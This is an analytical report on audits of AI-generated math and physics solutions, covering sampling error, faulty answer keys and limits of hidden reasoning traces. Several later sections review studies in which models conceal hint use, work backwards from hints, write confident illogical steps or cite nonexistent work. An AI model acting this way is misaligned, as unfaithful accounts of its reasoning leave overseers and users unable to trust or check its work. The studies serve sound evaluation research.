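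The survey's reviewers and the physicists could read the same hundred solutions and report 30% and 15% without objecting to any of the same ones, so pooling their figures gives a number with no clear meaning. Adding the survey's 6 of 13 to the physics audit's 24 of 154 gives 30 of 167, or 18%. Counting the two failed arguments instead of the 24 errors gives 8 of 167, or 5%. Both percentages also depend mostly on the physics audit, which supplied 154 of the 167 solutions. Converting one measure into another would require rereading the solutions.

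First Proof avoids some of this confusion by having its reviewers grade correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work separately. In October 2026 they judged seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions correct, but found adequate citations in only four. Even so, it can be unclear whether a proof is correct. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best system in the previous round had solved "six or seven" of the ten problems. The total was uncertain because some cases were borderline, and the graders passed proofs with minor flaws that the model could easily have fixed.

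### How much the small samples matter

Even a reviewer who never made a mistake couldn't get a precise rate from 13 traces. A Wilson interval shows the uncertainty. Roughly speaking, it contains all the underlying rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. If a share p of n solutions has a flaw, the ends of the 95% interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

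If four of the survey's 13 correct traces involved cheesing, p is 0.308. The numerator is then 0.455 ± 0.291 and the denominator is 1.296, so the interval runs from 13% to 58%. The next table repeats the calculation for other counts.

| Count | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 13 traces with cheesing (illustrative) | 31% | 13% to 58% |
| 6 of 13 traces with cheesing (the maximum) | 46% | 23% to 71% |
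| 24 of 154 physics solutions with a false step | 16% | 11% to 22% |
| 9 of 154 with a failed argument (strict reading) | 6% | 3% to 11% |
| 2 of 154 with a failed argument | 1% | 0.4% to 5% |

The strict reading in the fourth row counts all seven algebra and arithmetic slips as load-bearing. A simpler and better-known formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. For 2 of 154, it gives a range from −0.5% to 3.1%, which includes impossible negative rates.

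The physics intervals are still too narrow because they treat the 154 correct solutions as independent. Three models answered each question, and when one makes a false step, the others may well make one on the same question. The 154 solutions must come from at least 52 questions. In the worst case, either all or none of the solutions to each question would contain an error, and the 154 would be about as informative as 52 independent solutions. The interval for false steps would then widen to about 8% to 28%.

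Yeadon and colleagues accounted for this when they measured how well AI models find errors. They randomly resampled whole questions 2,000 times, with replacement, keeping each question's solutions together and recalculating the results each time. They present the two failed arguments as illustrations, not as evidence of how common such failures are. This caution is sensible because even the optimistic interval includes rates more than three times the observed one.

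Misclassified solutions add uncertainty that the Wilson formula does not account for. The physicists and the AI reviewers often disagreed about whether a solution contained an error, so uncertainty about the labels probably matters at least as much here as sample size.

The range of 30% to 70% for Tier 4 is wide because comments are missing, and it is not a confidence interval. The remaining authors could narrow it by supplying the missing comments, without any new problems or models.

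### Who chose the solutions

A confidence interval also assumes a random sample of the solutions it is meant to describe. Epoch AI doesn't explain who selected the survey's 29 traces from OpenAI's run, or how.

If the traces came from the run in which o3-mini-high scored 32%, about one in ten random samples of 29 would include at least 13 correct traces, as this one did. This is weak evidence that someone favored correct traces when choosing the sample. It doesn't show whether the correct traces were typical of the model's correct solutions, which matters more for the cheesing rate.

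According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's early results were on a set of 180 problems. A score of 32% therefore means about 58 correct answers, so the mathematicians probably read fewer than a quarter of the model's successful solutions. A company would prefer to share its model's better reasoning, which would make the reported cheesing rate too low. There is no evidence that OpenAI selected the traces this way, but outsiders can't rule it out.

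For Tier 4, Epoch chose the problems, favoring ones that a model had just solved for the first time. Adamczewski and Bloom see a similar weakness in reports of AI solutions to open problems, which they argue fall short of a systematic study. Striking solutions are worth reporting, but even a collection of them doesn't show what a model usually does.

The physics audit has the best design in this respect because, after filtering the questions, the researchers examined every model's solution to each one, whether or not the solution was interesting.

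### Authors as judges

Most of the Tier 4 verdicts come from people judging solutions to problems they wrote. They are good at noticing where a solution departs from their own, but if they recognize the right idea in a rough sketch, they can fill in the missing steps from memory, perhaps without realizing that the model left them out.

Authors' feelings about their problems may also affect their judgments. One who spent weeks making a problem hard may be quick to call an unexpected solution a shortcut, while another may be too delighted by it to look for gaps. It isn't clear which reaction is more common. First Proof's organizers removed the systems' names before review, which kept reviewers from being harsher or kinder to a particular company's model. Epoch's authors usually knew which model's solution they were reading, since their comments appeared in reports about that model.

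Readers can also easily take "as intended", as in Novak's comment on Deep Think, to mean "rigorous". A model can follow the intended method but leave out the hardest part of the proof, or use a different method and prove everything. As a measure of rigor, a cheesing score would be too favorable in the first case and too harsh in the second.

The intended solution can also be wrong. Epoch eventually found errors in a large share of FrontierMath's problems, so at least some models were compared with incorrect reasoning or answers.

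### One reader per solution

Epoch AI doesn't report whether different mathematicians gave the same trace similar ratings, so readers can't tell how much the survey's results depend on who rated each trace. If the 14 mathematicians all read different traces, each rated about two of the 29, and nobody could tell whether a low score reflected a bad trace or a strict mathematician.

In the physics audit, the researchers measured agreement between readers in a trial, but few solutions in the main study had a second human reader. The physicists returned 204 complete sets of labels for 198 different solutions, including some that the researchers later excluded. AI models also labelled all the solutions that the researchers kept.

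A single reading can miss many errors. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested AI judges on human-labelled solutions from the Hard2Verify benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, found only 62.5% of the false steps, although about 82% of the steps it flagged were false. A panel of three copies of a weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, beat each of the three stronger models it was compared with, by up to 12 points on a score that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms. Panels improved on single judges mostly by catching errors that one judge had missed.

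Mathematicians may read more carefully than these models, so the models' percentages can't be applied to them. But missed errors could matter more in the audits than in this test. The Hard2Verify solutions average about four false steps each, so a judge that overlooks one may still find another. A solution with a correct answer often has only one false step, and a reader who misses it will count the whole solution as sound.

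### Knowing that the answer is right

Audits of correct answers are prone to bias because the reviewers usually know that the answer is correct before they start. This knowledge is useful, since a model that produces the right seventy-digit number probably did most of the calculation correctly. But a reviewer who expects a sound argument may check a doubtful step less carefully or assume that the model had a good reason for it.

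Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that they knew the reference answers when they settled the final labels, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers. They also showed that AI reviewers' verdicts on the same argument depended on which answer they were told was correct. When seven models were told that a solution's wrong answer was right, they reported errors 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer.

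The experiment didn't include human reviewers, who may be harder to mislead. Still, reviewers in the audits probably overlooked some errors, so the count of 24 false steps and the survey's cheesing count may both be too low.

### The FrontierMath correction

An audit of correct answers relies on the answer key to identify them, and FrontierMath's keys turned out to be much less reliable than its reputation suggested.

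When it launched the benchmark, Epoch AI planned to strengthen its quality control with more expert review, larger rewards for finding errors and better peer review. Some errors still went unnoticed for a long time. Epoch corrected the faulty Tier 4 statement only in January 2026, then retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Two versions of GPT-5.2 were the only models to solve the corrected problem.

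Epoch then used AI models to help check the whole benchmark. On May 11, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but waited for people to check them before publishing new scores.

The corrected version came out on June 12. The table breaks down the 42% of problems affected. The percentages for each tier are calculated from Epoch AI's counts.

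| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors in the old version "small but critical". In the new version, the models ranked in much the same order but all scored higher, which suggests that the old version had often marked correct answers wrong. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

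If correct solutions to all 128 affected problems in Tiers 1–3 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored about 50% on the old version. The real maximum was probably higher, because a good solution can sometimes match the answer key even when the problem contains an error. But errors in the benchmark still accounted for some of the apparent limit on the models' ability.

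The AI-assisted review may also have been better at finding some errors than others. A model is likely to flag a wrong answer key when its own answer is different, but not when it makes the same mistake as the problem's author, because the two answers match. People checked the results, but if they concentrated on the flagged problems, they could have missed such errors. These would be especially misleading in an audit, because the model's wrong answer would count as correct.

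Epoch has since started examining other benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced Benchmark Reviews in October to provide consistent information about benchmark quality. Such reviews can make it safer to start an audit from a list of correct answers, though someone still has to read the models' arguments.

### Defective keys in Humanity's Last Exam

Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. They reported the errors to the exam's organizers and used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 questions in their main study. Without the corrections, they would have compared 42 AI solutions, 18% of the total, with faulty reference answers.

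One of the questions they dropped used Basquin's law, which describes how many cycles of stress a material can survive before it breaks. The answer depended on the maximum number of cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. A model could therefore get the physics right and still lose the point for choosing one million, and matching the key was partly luck.

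The rate of 16 in 99 applies only to physics questions that are text-only and need several steps of reasoning. It doesn't measure how many of the exam's mathematics questions have defective answer keys.

### What a wrong key does to an audit

A wrong answer key can remove correct solutions from the group that auditors read. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found an example in Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85.

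GPT-5 gave the complete answer, which is every pair with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), but the answer key listed only four pairs. The AI marker, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to treat the key as correct, so it marked GPT-5 wrong. An auditor who read only the solutions marked correct would miss this one, and might instead read a solution that tried a few small numbers and stopped at the same four pairs.

Ballon and colleagues examined 100 answers on which two AI markers disagreed and traced 14 of the disagreements to the dataset, including 11 to wrong or incomplete answer keys. Because they looked only at disputed answers, 14% isn't an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset.

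They also found a question with a correct answer key that asks for the smallest positive whole number that appears in none of the problems at a particular 2023 contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the correct answer and got credit, presumably because it remembered something about the contest or guessed well. An audit that included this question would record a failure of reasoning, even though no model could have derived the answer from the question alone.

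The same flaws may affect the o3-mini-high survey. If errors were as common among its problems as in the whole benchmark, about 12 of its 29 problems had errors. Suppose three of the 16 traces marked "incorrect" were actually correct, and four of the 13 originally marked correct involved cheesing. If all three extra solutions were rigorous, the cheesing rate would fall from 31% to 25%. If all three were heuristic, it would rise to 44%. Epoch AI's change log doesn't identify the corrected problems, so outsiders can't redo the count.

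The opposite mistake, in which a model matches a wrong key, can be more revealing. If the problem is stated correctly, the model's argument must contain an error, because sound reasoning can't lead to a false answer. The model may have made the same plausible assumption as the problem's author, or it may have seen the key. If the answer is a small whole number, the match could also be a coincidence. But if it is a twenty-digit number, the model almost certainly either repeated the author's mistake or copied the answer.

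## How far does hidden or summarized reasoning limit the audits?

Only the survey of o3-mini-high gave its readers a model's raw reasoning traces. Most other auditors judged text that the model wrote after finishing most of its work.

Hidden or summarized reasoning hardly affects the label "rigorous". A complete and correct proof is rigorous however the model found it, so a reader needs only the proof. The other labels depend much more on which text the reader sees.

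| Audit | What readers had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of o3-mini-high | Raw traces from OpenAI | The rest of the run's traces, its code and its tools |
| Evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Responses in the Gemini app | Raw traces, and any code or searches the app didn't show |
| Tier 4 reviews of GPT-5.2 Pro | Responses on the ChatGPT website | Raw traces |
| Physics audit | Solutions in numbered steps, written on request | Whatever the model did before it began writing |

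Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its own software kept timing out. Ono watched o4-mini's reasoning in Berkeley, but he probably saw a summary, because OpenAI doesn't normally show users the raw trace.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, as a level of access below the raw trace, the summary and the write-up. Each step from the activations to the write-up can lose information or add distortions. A summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. This warning about summaries is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't test it because they cover only activations and raw traces.

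### What each label loses

FrontierMath gives no credit for explanations, so a model that has proved a step in its raw trace may only assert it in its write-up. This may have happened in the GPT-5.2 solution whose prose Ono found lacking in rigor. Rules that treat every skipped step as unproved, like those of the Open Proof Corpus, therefore probably undercount rigorous solutions.

Deep Think's text sometimes refers to work that its readers couldn't see. Epoch AI gave it a second problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, about functions f on the rational numbers that satisfy a certain condition. The problem asks for the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take. The answer is 2, but in nine of ten runs Deep Think answered 1. In some of these solutions, it seemed to have accepted an argument in its hidden reasoning and found a gap only while writing it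 up. It called the hidden part "the thought process" and "the thought block". In these cases the write-up disclosed the gap, but if it had given only the conclusion, a reader couldn't have known whether any argument supported it.

Heuristic reasoning usually shows in the small cases a model tries, which an answer or summary can easily omit. In some runs on the stack-sorting problem, Deep Think's answer included its calculations for small n, which made the extrapolation obvious. A summary could accurately state that the model found a formula for the average number of descents and applied it to n = 10¹², whether the model had proved the formula, guessed it from four cases or remembered it from a known theorem. Published proofs also rarely list the examples that suggested the theorem, so a model that has learned from them may leave out its own examples without any intention to mislead.

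A guess is easiest to spot when the model defends it badly, as Deep Think did with the snail. A stronger model might start from the same unexplained 3, search for a strategy that needs only three attempts, and write a rigorous proof. A reader of the raw trace would still learn that the answer came first. It would be worse if the model started from 3, failed to find a proof, and wrote a wrong argument convincing enough for a tired reader to accept.

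A model may recall a result without any of these texts showing it. It can remember a formula without searching for it, and the first line of its raw trace may already use the formula. Citations don't establish whether the model took a result from the cited source or derived it, and neither does their absence. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried Deep Think on eight problems from his own research, and in six cases it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. He concluded that he would have to check its references by hand every time.

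### How much a summary keeps

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that models' hidden reasoning was more detailed than the summaries developers provide. FrontierMath traces can be extremely long, so a summary can omit much of the reasoning.

Some of the detail that a summary leaves out is useless to an auditor, such as arithmetic that the model repeats several times. But a summary might also leave out the fact that the model stated its answer before deriving it. That fact is an important but ambiguous clue, because the model may have remembered the answer, guessed it or worked it out without writing the steps down.

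Sometimes there is no reasoning summary to read. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, used OpenAI models that spent roughly 1,700 to 3,500 tokens on hidden reasoning. The summary of that reasoning was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt and settings. The researchers considered the summaries too unreliable to score, so they graded only the final assessments.

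Even when a summary is available, it may not help readers much. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten problems like those in the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI model. Those who saw a summary beside the model's answer did about as well as those who saw only the answer. A mathematician reading about their own field would probably get more out of a summary. Yeadon and colleagues cite an experiment in which the usefulness of summaries and traces for predicting whether an answer was correct depended heavily on how strong the reader was.

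### Faithfulness

Access to raw traces would not fully solve the problem, because a trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately report the process that produced the answer. In a footnote to the o3-mini-high survey, Epoch AI acknowledges potential problems with faithfulness, but it didn't prioritize investigating them. The fourteen mathematicians therefore rated the model's written reasoning, which may differ from how it reached its answers.

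Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to assess both whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer, and whether it is valid, meaning that the reasoning is sound. A trace can be valid but unfaithful, as when the model remembers an answer and attaches a sound proof to it, or faithful but invalid, as when the trace accurately records a bad guess. An auditor can judge validity by reading the trace but needs other evidence to judge faithfulness.

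*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The written solution looked like an ordinary calculation, with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. When the researchers traced the model's internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and picked 0.8 because it gave the desired result.

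*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports the measurement closest to the audits. The researchers tested six models on 215 problems from the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, after excluding problems with easily guessed answers. They kept only solutions with correct answers and looked for clearly illogical steps that the model never admitted were illogical. An AI judge picked out the steps that each argument depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers then read every solution it flagged.

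One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which make the left side 14, and noted that no whole number c fits. It then wrote that, after "careful examination of the constraints", it had found no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. The text contains no such examination.

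The missing proof is short. For n ≥ 3, b has to be even, because the other two terms are. Then 2aⁿ is a multiple of 4, so a is even too, and 4cⁿ is a multiple of 8, so c is even. Halving a, b and c gives a smaller solution, and whole numbers can't be halved forever. A similar argument with 3 in place of 2 handles n = 2. The model might have found this proof without showing it, but the written text gives only one failed example, which is almost no evidence for infinitely many cases. Judged by that text, the answer is close to a guess.

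Models trained to reason at length took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often than ordinary models. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one again, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Memorized answers can't explain all the shortcuts, because the researchers also confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases on the 2024 exam, which appeared after the models' training data ended.

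In separate chats, the strongest models recognized the bad steps in their own solutions as illogical. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of the errors, and they treat the written steps as an inaccurate account of how the models got their answers. They may be right, but people also overlook mistakes while writing and notice them on rereading. The study is stronger evidence that correct answers can come with illogical steps, stated confidently, than that a different, hidden process produced those answers.

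Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying it. In the FrontierMath survey, then, a trace with an unproved conjecture is good evidence of heuristic reasoning, while a trace without an obvious shortcut is weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. A complete proof is an exception, because a reader can check it without trusting the model's account of its reasoning.

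### Comparing the trace with the answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how much of a raw reasoning trace is missing from the text shown to the user. Its design follows a 2025 test that Anthropic compared to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and checking whether the student admits using it.

Young gave 12 openly available models 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the hinted answer instead of the correct one. Young then searched the raw trace and the visible answer for words connected with the hint.

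| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace and visible answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Raw trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the visible answers would have missed the hint in about 67% of cases, compared with about 12% for someone who read only the raw traces. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so an auditor can't assume that one model's write-ups disclose as much as another's.

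A remembered answer is somewhat like a hint, since the model has it before doing any work. But all of Young's cases ended in wrong answers, while the audits cover correct ones. The word search was also crude, since it could miss a paraphrase or count a word like "source" or "pattern" that had nothing to do with the hint. The percentages probably don't apply to FrontierMath, though the direction of the difference very likely does.

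A raw trace can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations while they were still reasoning. The models had often settled on an answer early, especially on easier questions. Remarks like "Wait" seemed to come in responses where the model was really uncertain. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model can settle on one of a few options much sooner than on a seventy-digit number, so settling early may be less common on research problems.

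Even a faithful trace may be hard to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models partial traces from 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weaker models could then finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces were the second least helpful. Kimi-K2-Thinking, by contrast, had high accuracy and the most helpful traces. A strong model can skip steps that its reader needs, which is a difficulty for mathematicians as well as for the weaker models in the study.

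### What developers release, and why

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped giving software developers readable raw traces, according to Panfilov and colleagues. Users get either a summary of the reasoning or nothing. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study for this reason. But anyone can run an openly available model and save the whole trace.

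Panfilov and colleagues give commercial protection as a main reason for hiding reasoning traces, since competitors can train their own models on good ones. Traces can also expose private data, harmful information or the workings of a model's safety training. OpenAI gave another reason when it introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024. It wanted to monitor the hidden reasoning for signs of bad behavior, and it thought this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. Training the trace to be presentable could teach the model to hide those signs, and OpenAI didn't want to show users an unpolished trace. It also listed competitive advantage as a consideration.

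These are serious reasons not to publish every trace, but a company could still show a few dozen to mathematicians who agree to keep them private.

OpenAI has released more about its research results than about its benchmark answers, but still not the raw traces. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with "a model's narration of its thinking process" for each result. Willison (2026) described this narration as a model's reconstruction from unpublished traces. He complained that OpenAI hadn't released the prompts, and wanted to know how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

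The October release covered 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the results came with prompts, and that the same ten came with condensed accounts of the model's attempts. They objected to OpenAI calling these accounts "reasoning traces". This report calls them summarized traces, and they cover less than 3% of the problems. OpenAI did disclose that it had posed about 4,000 problems.

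OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the problems. Such a proof is excellent evidence that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show how the model found it. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and nobody had confirmed this when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

### Partial remedies

Confidential access to raw traces would help most, and the o3-mini-high survey shows that a developer can arrange it. The next such survey would be more informative if the auditors chose the sample and also received the code. Length would be an obstacle, because a trace that used all the tokens Epoch allows would run to several hundred thousand words and take days to read. A reader could start by finding where the final answer first appears and then examine what came just before it. Roytburg and colleagues built a detector that finds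 this point automatically.

Logs of a model's code and web searches are shorter than its full reasoning, and they are harder to embellish than a write-up because they record what the model did. If a log showed a program that sorts every list of three or four numbers, that would suggest the model extrapolated its formula from small cases. A search log could show whether GPT-5.4 Pro found the 2011 preprint that seems to have saved it so much work. Epoch should be able to keep such logs when a model runs in Epoch's own software, but not when the tools run inside a company's app. Logs can still mislead, because a model can work through four small cases without running any code, and a model that has proved a formula may sensibly test it on small cases too.

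Repeated runs need no special access, and they showed that Deep Think had two ways of finding the stack-sorting formula. If a model takes a shortcut in half of its correct solutions, the chance that five further correct solutions all avoid it is about 3%. But repeated runs show what the model usually does, and the solution that was marked correct may have been unusual. Hard problems can also require many runs. GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem once in 11 attempts, so five more correct solutions might take another 55. Outsiders who want to rerun a problem need the exact prompt, which Epoch publishes for its set of unsolved research problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, along with some initial AI attempts.

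Altered problems work best when the writer knows where a tempting pattern breaks. In the public sample about points on a curve, the formula 5ⁿ + 1 is correct unless n is a multiple of 6. An evaluator could ask for the number of points over the fields of size 5¹⁷ and 5¹⁸. A model that extends the pattern from small cases would get only the first right, while a model that uses the Weil conjectures correctly would get both right. The evaluator could therefore detect the heuristic without seeing a reasoning trace. Hass's harder version of his problem was a similar check, though a model using a shortcut could still have passed it. A model that has memorized a general formula would pass both tests.

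Evaluators can also ask for a proof. Asking only after the model has answered doesn't change how it finds the answer, but a successful proof then shows only that the model can prove the result now, not that it had done so when it answered. A failed proof suggests that the model didn't have one earlier, since a model that had already proved the result should usually be able to repeat the argument. Someone still has to check the proofs, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Lean could do much of this checking for answer-checked problems, because the theorem only has to state that the stored answer is correct. An expert would then have to compare one formal statement with the original question, which is much less work than checking a long proof.
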